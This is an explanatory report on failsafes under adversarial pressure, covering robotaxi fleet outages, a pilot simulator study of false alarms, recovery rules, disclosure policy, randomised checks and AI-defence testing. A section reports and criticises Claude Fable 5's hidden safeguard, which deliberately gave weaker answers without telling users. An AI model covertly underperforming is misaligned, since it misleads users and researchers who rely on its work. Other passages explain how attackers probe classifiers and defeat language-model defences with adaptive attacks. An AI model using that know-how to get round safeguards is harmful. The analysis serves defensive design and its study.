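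Cummings called for regulators to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman wanted companies to prove that their fleets could cope with an earthquake. Both thought operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. This makes sense because a rule that is safe for 50 cars may not be safe for 800, even if the software stays the same.

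Extra staff would help with surprises that the software doesn't cover. Waymo's blackout setting didn't help in November 2026, when heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets and several of its cars stopped in traffic. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes a newspaper account of a passenger whose car blocked a road while three specialists spent half an hour getting it into the right lane. At that rate, a small team can free only a few cars an hour. Waymo suspended the service for the rest of the day, but by then stopped cars were blocking the streets.

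Waiting can also create new problems. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some Waymos ran out of charge during the gridlock of 4 July 2026. A car with a flat battery cannot drive away when the road clears, so a crew has to recover it.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

San Francisco's cars stopped one after another as the queue grew, but in Wuhan, China, a whole fleet seems to have stopped almost together. According to Caixin Global (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, GDN Online reports. Police said nobody was hurt and blamed a "system failure".

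Passengers could open the doors, but some were on elevated roads with fast traffic around them. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that one woman, surnamed Zhou, spent a long time trying to reach customer service, which promised to send someone. No one had come after an hour and a half. Passing traffic police eventually rescued her, and the company still charged her the full fare.

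The cause remains uncertain. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese news site, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and each then stopped where it was as its minimal risk manoeuvre. But Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the commentary is right, the rule may have looked reasonable for each car on its own. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each stopped by a fault 0.1% of the time, an average of one car is stopped at any moment. If the faults are independent, more than five cars are almost never stopped at once. If all the faults come from one shared connection, all 1,000 cars are stopped together for nearly nine hours a year, and none are stopped the rest of the time. Traffic can easily get around one stopped car, but 1,000 would overwhelm the city's roads,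 the company's phone lines and the recovery crews.

A safety analysis therefore needs to cover what could stop many cars at once, as well as how often one car stops. Shared connections, maps and software updates are obvious candidates. They would also attract an adversary, because disrupting one shared part takes less work than obstructing 100 cars separately.

The commentary reports that a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to control itself sensibly when communications are unstable or remote help fails. This would make the fallback depend less on the connection. The cars would still share their software, so a flaw in the new behaviour could affect all of them. An operator can reduce that risk by installing each update on a few cars first.

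### False alarms in the cockpit

Repeated false alarms can also lead people to switch a failsafe off. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, tested this in a flight simulator with 30 airline pilots who were qualified to fly the Airbus A320 or had been in the past few years. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three flights of about half an hour, during which the researchers simulated attacks on different safety systems.

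One was the collision-avoidance system. It first warns of nearby traffic, and if another aircraft gets too close, it instructs the pilot to climb or descend, which the pilot must do within seconds. Pilots can leave the system fully on, limit it to traffic warnings, or switch it off. The researchers had planned up to ten alerts per flight for aircraft that did not exist.

Nearly every pilot obeyed the instructions while the system was fully on, making steep climbs and descents for nothing. But 26 of the 30 eventually turned it down, after 4.5 false instructions on average. Their final settings were:

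| Final setting | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Fully on | 4 |
| Traffic warnings only | 15 |
| Off | 11 |

The pilots had good reasons. Some said they normally received one such instruction a year at most, so several in half an hour pointed to a fault. Air traffic control could not see the supposed aircraft either. Obeying took attention away from the rest of the flight and could have injured people in the cabin or brought the plane close to real traffic. But the chance of meeting a real aircraft was no lower than before, and pilots who switched the system off no longer had its protection.

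The traffic-warnings setting probably limited the damage, because without it more of those 15 pilots might have turned everything off. Designers of other failsafes could offer a similar middle setting, so that operators who are tired of false alarms can turn off the most disruptive response and keep the information.

In another flight, a false alarm warned the pilots just before landing that they were too close to the ground. Twenty abandoned the landing, and ten landed anyway. On the second attempt, 11 of the 20 switched the alarm off and eight landed while it sounded. The remaining pilot abandoned that landing too, then switched the alarm off for the third attempt. Good weather and flat ground made ignoring the alarm fairly safe, and several pilots said they would have been more cautious in poor visibility.

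The simulator differed from a real cockpit in ways that could have affected the results. Each pilot flew without a co-pilot and used generic controls, and eight said the setup limited them heavily. The pilots also knew the study was about cyberattacks, which may have made them quicker to dismiss an alarm. However, all 30 said they would have handled the collision-avoidance alerts the same way in a real aircraft.

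Some pilots said they had no checklist for false collision alerts. Nearly all thought simulator training for such attacks could be valuable, though some warned that it might teach pilots to distrust warnings that are usually right. Training cannot stop the false alerts. In a later simulation of next-generation collision-avoidance software, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues found that an attacker could trigger an alert in 44% of cases, and in 79% at lower altitudes.

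### Restarting after a failsafe

Most of the pilots who turned down the collision-avoidance system said they would not trust it again later in the flight, so the effect of the false alerts would have outlasted the attack. Any failsafe needs a rule for returning to normal operation, and an adversary who knows the rule can exploit it.

| Recovery rule | How an adversary can abuse it | How it can delay honest users |
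|---|---|---|
| Restart automatically after a fixed time | Keep the real danger in place until the system restarts | Very little |
| Restart automatically, but wait longer after each trigger | Turn a few false alarms into a long outage | A run of accidental faults has the same effect |
| Let anyone nearby reset it | Reset it while the danger is still present | Very little |
| Let only authorised staff reset it | Overload the staff, or steal their passwords | Users wait for someone to become free |

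Automatic restart suits failsafes that fire often and guard against brief dangers. A car that brakes for a pedestrian should set off again once the pedestrian has crossed, without asking anyone. Automatic restart is a bad choice where the danger can persist out of sight. A worker who presses a factory's emergency stop may have an arm inside the machine, so European machinery law has long required that releasing the button only permit a restart, not cause one. After a language model refuses, a retry is pointless while the text that caused the refusal is still in the conversation.

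Lengthening the wait after each trigger protects a system that keeps failing, but it also lets an adversary keep the system out of action for longer by causing false alarms. If the wait starts at one minute and doubles each time, six false alarms keep the system out of action for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 minutes, compared with six minutes if the wait stayed at one. A website that locks an account after five wrong passwords has the same weakness, because anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner. Designers can cap the wait and let an authenticated operator cancel it.

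Manual reset is safer when someone needs to inspect the scene, but the designer must decide who may authorise it. In February 2026 Waymo said that its ordinary remote workers gave the cars advice and that only its US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). This limits the harm a careless or dishonest worker can do, but it also leaves fewer people able to clear a blocked road, which matters most when many cars stop together.

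Police and firefighters are often the first to reach a stopped car, and they moved at least two during the San Francisco power cut. City officials said at the March hearing that moving cars should not be first responders' job, and Waymo agreed that it had relied on them too much. First responders still need to be able to move the cars, because an ambulance cannot wait for a company's recovery crew.

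A person's approval does not guarantee that a restart is safe, since a remote worker sees only what the cameras show and may be hurrying through a long queue. Robotaxi companies told US Senator Ed Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. The car should therefore run its own checks after a person approves the restart, and the person should be able to see why the car stopped.

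Restarting a whole fleet at once can cause a second surge of requests for help. If 800 cars resume together and one in ten needs help, the remote staff immediately receive 80 requests. Computer engineers avoid this kind of surge by making each machine wait a random time before it reconnects. Waymo did something similar when it sent its parked cars back to their depots "in waves".

After a large failure, a company or regulator also has to decide when the service may reopen. Waymo resumed most of its San Francisco service the next day. Apollo Go stayed closed in Wuhan for about four months, and China suspended new permits for driverless cars across the industry, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorities allowed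 permits again in July. In August, Apollo Go returned to a few outlying districts, where the roads are simpler.

Reopening in stages limits the harm if the fault is still there. But passengers cannot judge whether Baidu has fixed the cause, because it has not explained the failure. Reopening quickly avoids a long closure but risks repeating the failure. Waymo resumed service before it had finished analysing what went wrong, and a second power cut that week might have caused the same jam.

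A long closure could also reward sabotage. If one evening's disruption shuts a service for four months, a competitor or hostile state gains far more from the closure than from the stopped cars. Regulators can reduce this incentive by deciding in advance what evidence a company must provide to reopen. In its January filing, Waymo asked California to let the commission's staff restore most suspended permits without a decision by the commissioners. Waymo would benefit from a faster process, but a clear procedure would also make the length of a closure depend more on whether a company has fixed the fault and less on publicity about the incident.

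Regulators can also examine a company's recovery plans before anything goes wrong. When Waymo sought approval from the California Public Utilities Commission in 2026, staff asked for more information, and in May the company supplied its procedures for keeping riders safe during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

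## What to publish, what to keep secret and how to test

If Baidu explained in full why its cars stopped in Wuhan, passengers could better judge the service, but a saboteur might learn how to stop 100 cars at once. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a failsafe should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works, but the principle doesn't settle how much an operator should publish, or when.

### When disclosure helps

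Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, set out in 2004 to explain when each is right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his article. He asks how much disclosure would help attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed. He also asks how much it would help defenders, by teaching them to fix the weakness or by warning more of them about it. Swire named the four possible combinations, and each has examples among failsafes:

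| Swire's name | Helps attackers | Helps defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Little | A lot | The method for authenticating a stop command |
| Military | A lot | Little | The key now in use |
| Information sharing | A lot | A lot | A newly found way to force a stop |
| Public domain | Little | Little | The fact that driverless cars brake for pedestrians |

A newly found way to force an AI system to stop is the hardest finding to disclose safely, because attackers can read the same announcement as the engineers who must fix the flaw.

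How long a secret lasts depends on how often attackers can try. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but later ones learn to walk around it and can tell others where it is. Hiding a defence therefore works best when attackers come only once, learn nothing from the attempt, or cannot share what they learn. Attackers of computer systems usually try again, learn from their attempts and share what they find. Swire cites a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

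Swire contrasts a pit, which is revealed once someone falls in, with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing. Most failsafes resemble the pit, because a stopped train or a refused answer shows everybody that the trigger worked. An operator can therefore usually keep its monitoring secret for longer than its triggers. For instance, a company might publish that its software refuses certain requests, but not how many refusals lead the company to investigate an account.

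Secrecy can also give developers time to fix a flaw. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, explain that computer security researchers generally favour staged disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and then tells the public. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws disclosed this way with flaws announced to everyone at once. Immediate announcements led to attacks that began earlier, spread faster and reached more targets.

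The researchers used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, according to their summary on an LSE blog. The total number of attacks was about the same whether disclosure was immediate or delayed, because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. A delay therefore gives defenders more time before attacks begin, but this helps only if they use it. The US railway industry had two decades to fix its train-brake flaw before the public advisory, and had not done so.

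Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security and keeps out people who could find mistakes. But publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will look for mistakes. The longer version of their paper cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

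Openness also helps people who never read the documents. Most people who bank online can't evaluate the encryption, but they benefit when independent experts can. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to state clearly what a system does not protect against, as security engineers do. A railway might write that authentication prevents outsiders from forging a stop command but that a jammer can still halt trains within range. Attackers gain little from this disclosure because any radio engineer already knows it, but it lets a hospital that depends on the line plan for an interruption.

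Sceptics of AI transparency worry about trade secrets and misuse. They also argue that people can game a measure once they know it, a point that Hall and colleagues think has no good parallel in computer security. For example, a classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold. If the company published the scoring model and the threshold, anyone could adjust a request on their own computer until it scored low enough.

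AI flaws can also be slow to fix. The longer version cites AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, because vulnerabilities in biology are also hard to repair. If a weakness in a classifier takes six months to correct, announcing it right away gives attackers that long to exploit it. This is a good reason to delay publishing a particular weakness, but not to hide which subjects the classifier covers or what happens when it fires, since honest users need to know both.

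### Instructions for emergency crews

A firefighter who finds a robotaxi blocking the entrance to a burning building needs to know how to move it. California requires companies that test cars without a driver to prepare a plan for police and other emergency services. The plan must explain how to contact the company's remote staff, how to get the car off the road, how to tell whether the car is in self-driving mode and, if possible, how to turn that mode off. Waymo publishes such a guide on its website.

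Swire's model supports publication here. He concluded that secrecy suits an army, which can identify its own people and order them to carry out a defence. He found that disclosure helps more when the defenders are many outsiders who can't be informed without also informing attackers. Emergency crews are closer to those outsiders than to an army, since they work for many separate agencies and include volunteers and crews from neighbouring counties. A manual they all carried would be at least as hard to keep secret as the codebooks Kerckhoffs worried about.

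A company should therefore write its guide assuming that thieves and pranksters will read it. Instructions for keeping a car stationary can be public, because a false stop usually does less harm than a false start. Taking control of the car should require something the guide does not provide, such as approval from remote staff who have checked the caller's identity with the local dispatch centre. This check has to be quick, and crews need another way to move the car if the company keeps them on hold, as Waymo did with San Francisco's dispatchers during the power cut.

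### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. On page 13, the company disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with building the most advanced language models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but the blogger thezvi quotes the original in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

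The safeguard could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity, or apply a small modification made by extra training. Fable would still answer, but less capably. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a silent switch to a less capable model, but according to the original passage, Fable would not fall back to a different model.

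Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company worries about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it also wanted a technical barrier because some developers would ignore the terms. A spokesperson also told *Fortune* that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their AI chips.

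Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calling the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". He thought it supported the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI reports a more practical concern, that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model's abilities.

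Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought the company should drop this category of refusals entirely.

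Anthropic reversed the policy on the evening of 10 June, a day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand attackers' probing. An invisible one could be narrower, which had allowed Anthropic to launch quickly with very few false positives. It said that making the safeguard visible would therefore produce more false positives while it improved its classifiers.

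Anthropic was right about probing, because hiding a safeguard makes it more expensive. Suppose one rewording in 1,000 gets past a classifier and each attempt costs two cents. If blocks are visible, an attacker can keep trying until a request goes through, which takes about 1,000 attempts and costs $20. If the safeguard is hidden, every attempt produces an answer, and the attacker has to test each one to see whether it is any good. If each test costs $50 in computing time, the search costs about $50,000.

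A company can compensate for easier probing by blocking a wider range of requests around the dangerous ones, but this catches more harmless requests. thezvi accepts this part of Anthropic's reasoning but still thinks a visible safeguard that fires ten times as often does less damage than a hidden one. In a million requests, the hidden safeguard would have weakened about 300 answers. The visible one would send 3,000 requests to Opus, which is still a good model. If users of the hidden version worried about 3% of their requests, they would doubt 30,000 answers, nearly all of them unaffected.

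The critics were right that honest users need to know when a failsafe has fired. A user who sees that Opus has answered can appeal, rephrase the question or use another tool, but one who unknowingly receives weakened code may spend a week looking for a mistake of their own. The secrecy would probably also have failed against its main targets, because a rich company, unlike most students, can repeat a request many times and compare the results with its own work.

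Anthropic's commercial interests made the secrecy harder to defend. In a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire distinguishes secrecy for security from secrecy to beat competitors. Anthropic had both motives, since slowing other developers might reduce a danger and would also protect its lead. If a safeguard is visible, outsiders can check whether it blocks more than its stated purpose requires, even though they cannot know the company's motives.

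A visible fallback is also easier to test, because the replacement is a model that Anthropic has already evaluated. The hidden safeguard changed Fable while it was running. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version did not increase signs of distress.

Developers can tell users that a safeguard has fired without telling them how close they came to avoiding it. That information would speed up an attacker's search, as it did for Wan and colleagues' fuzzer. A classifier that reports only "blocked" and the general subject gives honest users most of what they need, and gives attackers less guidance than a numerical score would.

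### Secrets that do not reveal the design

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) gives two conditions for a secret that a machine-learning defence may rely on. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by using the system. A cryptographic key meets both conditions. A classifier's threshold usually fails the second, because an attacker can estimate it by making enough attempts.

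A fresh random choice also meets both conditions. Swire imagines a defender who fills in some of the pits between attacks and digs new ones in unpredictable places, which makes the last attacker's map useless. The defender can announce that the pits move, as long as nobody can predict where.

Suppose a railway has two signalling sites, A and B, and one team that can guard only one of them each night. A saboteur gains 3 by attacking A when it is unguarded and 1 by attacking B, but loses 3 if the team is there. If the railway always guards A, the saboteur attacks B. If it chooses at random, the saboteur has to consider the average result:

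| Published plan | Average result of attacking A | Average result of attacking B |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | −3 | +1 |
| Guard each site half the time | 0 | −1 |
| Guard A on 60% of nights, B on 40% | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Under the third plan, the saboteur expects to lose at either site, so publishing the 60% figure does not weaken the plan. It may even strengthen it by discouraging someone who hoped to find both sites unguarded. The railway must hide only tonight's choice, which it can make at the last moment with a random number generator. A manager who picks sites by instinct may fall into a pattern that an observer can learn.

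The general rule depends on how much the saboteur stands to lose. Let a and b be the gains from attacking the two sites unguarded, L the loss from being caught, and q the chance that the team guards A. Both attacks lose on average if

a / (a + L) < q < L / (b + L).

A suitable q exists only if L² is greater than a × b. In the example, L² is 9 and a × b is 3, and any q between 50% and 75% works. If the saboteur lost only 1 by being caught, no schedule would deter both attacks, and the railway would need a second team or a heavier penalty.

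This is why random checks deter a person who might go to prison better than an anonymous user who can open another account. If a random check catches half of all attempts and there is no penalty for getting caught, someone who tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once. Randomness is also a bad way to decide whether a failsafe responds to danger. A car must brake for every pedestrian, but its operator can randomly choose which recordings to review or which depots to inspect.

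Police at Los Angeles International Airport put this idea into practice in 2007, when they began using a program called ARMOR to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols. It gave more weight to more valuable targets, much like the 60% plan.

The timing of tests can stay secret too. A robotaxi company could promise to test its emergency hotline at least twice a month, choose the times at random, and publish the waiting times afterwards. Staff could not prepare for a particular test, and the public would still learn how well the hotline worked.

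### What developers may redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

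New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers make redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy and legally confidential information. On request, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could see a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

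Both approaches let a developer publish a failsafe's purpose and general design without publishing its keys or exact thresholds. Under both, a developer may redact text to protect the public or to protect its business, which are Swire's two motives. Readers can't tell from a redaction which motive applied, so California's requirement to give a reason is useful. A regulator who can read the original text can check that reason, but the public has to trust it.

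Neither law clearly settles the central question in the Fable dispute. Both deal with documents and reports about severe risks, not with telling users when a safeguard has weakened their answers. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in its system card, so a duty to publish would not have prevented the problem.

### Testing with an informed attacker

Developers tend to test a defence against attacks they already know and then report that it works. Carlini and colleagues instead tell evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the defence and has designed an attack specifically for it. Only a replaceable secret, such as a key or a fresh random number, may stay hidden from the testers.

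The rule makes a large difference to the results. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 of the published defences they examined, which were meant to protect models from inputs altered to fool them. The developers had tried to test these defences against informed attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

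Those studies mainly tested whether attackers could get past a defence. A failsafe also needs the opposite test, where people try to set it off when there is no danger. The testers should have the design documents, the code, and a copy of the system to practise on where a successful attack cannot hurt anyone. They should try both to set off the failsafe and to prevent it from firing. After each repair they need to devise a new attack, because if the old one fails, that may show only that the developers blocked that method.

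Four measurements describe how well a failsafe withstands forced triggering:

- **Frequency:** the share of attempts that set it off.
- **Cost:** the money, time, equipment and access that each attempt requires, and the risk of being caught.
- **Harm:** what happens to users and bystanders in the worst place or at the worst time, as well as on average.
- **Recovery:** the time until the last affected user is back to normal, including any queue for human help.

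Measuring only the frequency can lead designers to choose the wrong system. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed and c the cost of each attempt. A forced trigger then costs the attacker c / s on average. If each one does harm H, a dollar spent on the attack buys harm of

s × H / c.

Suppose each attempt to force a shutdown costs an attacker one dollar on either of two systems. The first system stops in 50% of attempts and takes an hour to recover, so each dollar causes an average of 30 minutes of disruption. The second stops in 80% of attempts but recovers in two minutes, so each dollar causes an average of 1.6 minutes. The second system is easier to shut down, but an attacker with the same budget causes far less disruption.

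Testers must also check how many real dangers the failsafe misses, because a developer can eliminate forced triggers by disconnecting it. Zhang and colleagues tested defences against forced refusals, but those defences missed too many real dangers.

Anthropic's system card shows how narrow a single measurement can be. On a set of tasks about exploiting weaknesses in browser software, Fable's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This measures how often the safeguards caught openly dangerous work, and shows that they often did so well after the work had begun. It does not measure how well they catch disguised work, or how easily a stranger's text could trigger them by mistake. Anthropic tested resistance to attack separately, with help from the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders, and concluded that breaking these safeguards was extremely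 difficult but possible.

Even if testers attack a failsafe 300 times and never succeed, the true success rate could still be about 1%. This figure comes from a standard statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of attempts. At a 1% rate, an attacker who can try 10,000 times might succeed about 100 times. The estimate also assumes that real attackers will be no more skilful than the testers.

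Tests should include the people who operate the system. The pilots in the flight simulator turned off a collision warning that was working as designed, which a test of the software alone would have missed. A robotaxi company could run a drill in which remote staff suddenly receive many requests at once and measure how long the last car waits.

### Article 15 and NIST's controls

Once it applies, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. The article lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to do this.

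The article's duty to resist unauthorised interference includes, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as tampering with training data or feeding the model inputs that cause mistakes. A document written to make a model refuse wrongly seems to be one such input. But the article mentions failsafes only as a remedy for faults, and does not explicitly require anyone to test what happens when an adversary triggers a failsafe.

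The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*, from which federal agencies select according to risk. Private companies can use it voluntarily. Several controls deal with safe failure:

| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| SC-24, fail in known state | Fail into a state chosen in advance and preserve specified information |
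| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Carry out chosen procedures when specified failures occur |
| CP-12, safe mode | Restrict operation when specified conditions arise |
| SC-7(18), fail secure | Keep the system secure if a device guarding its boundary, such as a firewall, fails |
| CP-10, recovery and reconstitution | Return the system to a known state within a chosen time |

SC-24's requirement to preserve information might have helped after the Saudi refinery's first shutdown. Another control, SC-30(2), calls for randomness in an organisation's operations to make them harder for attackers to predict.

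The organisation decides which failures, states and recovery times to write into most of these controls. If it lists only accidental faults, it can comply with the controls and still have a plan that an adversary could easily exploit. A railway that also listed a forged emergency signal would have to decide beforehand where its trains should stop, what staff should check, and who may restart the trains.
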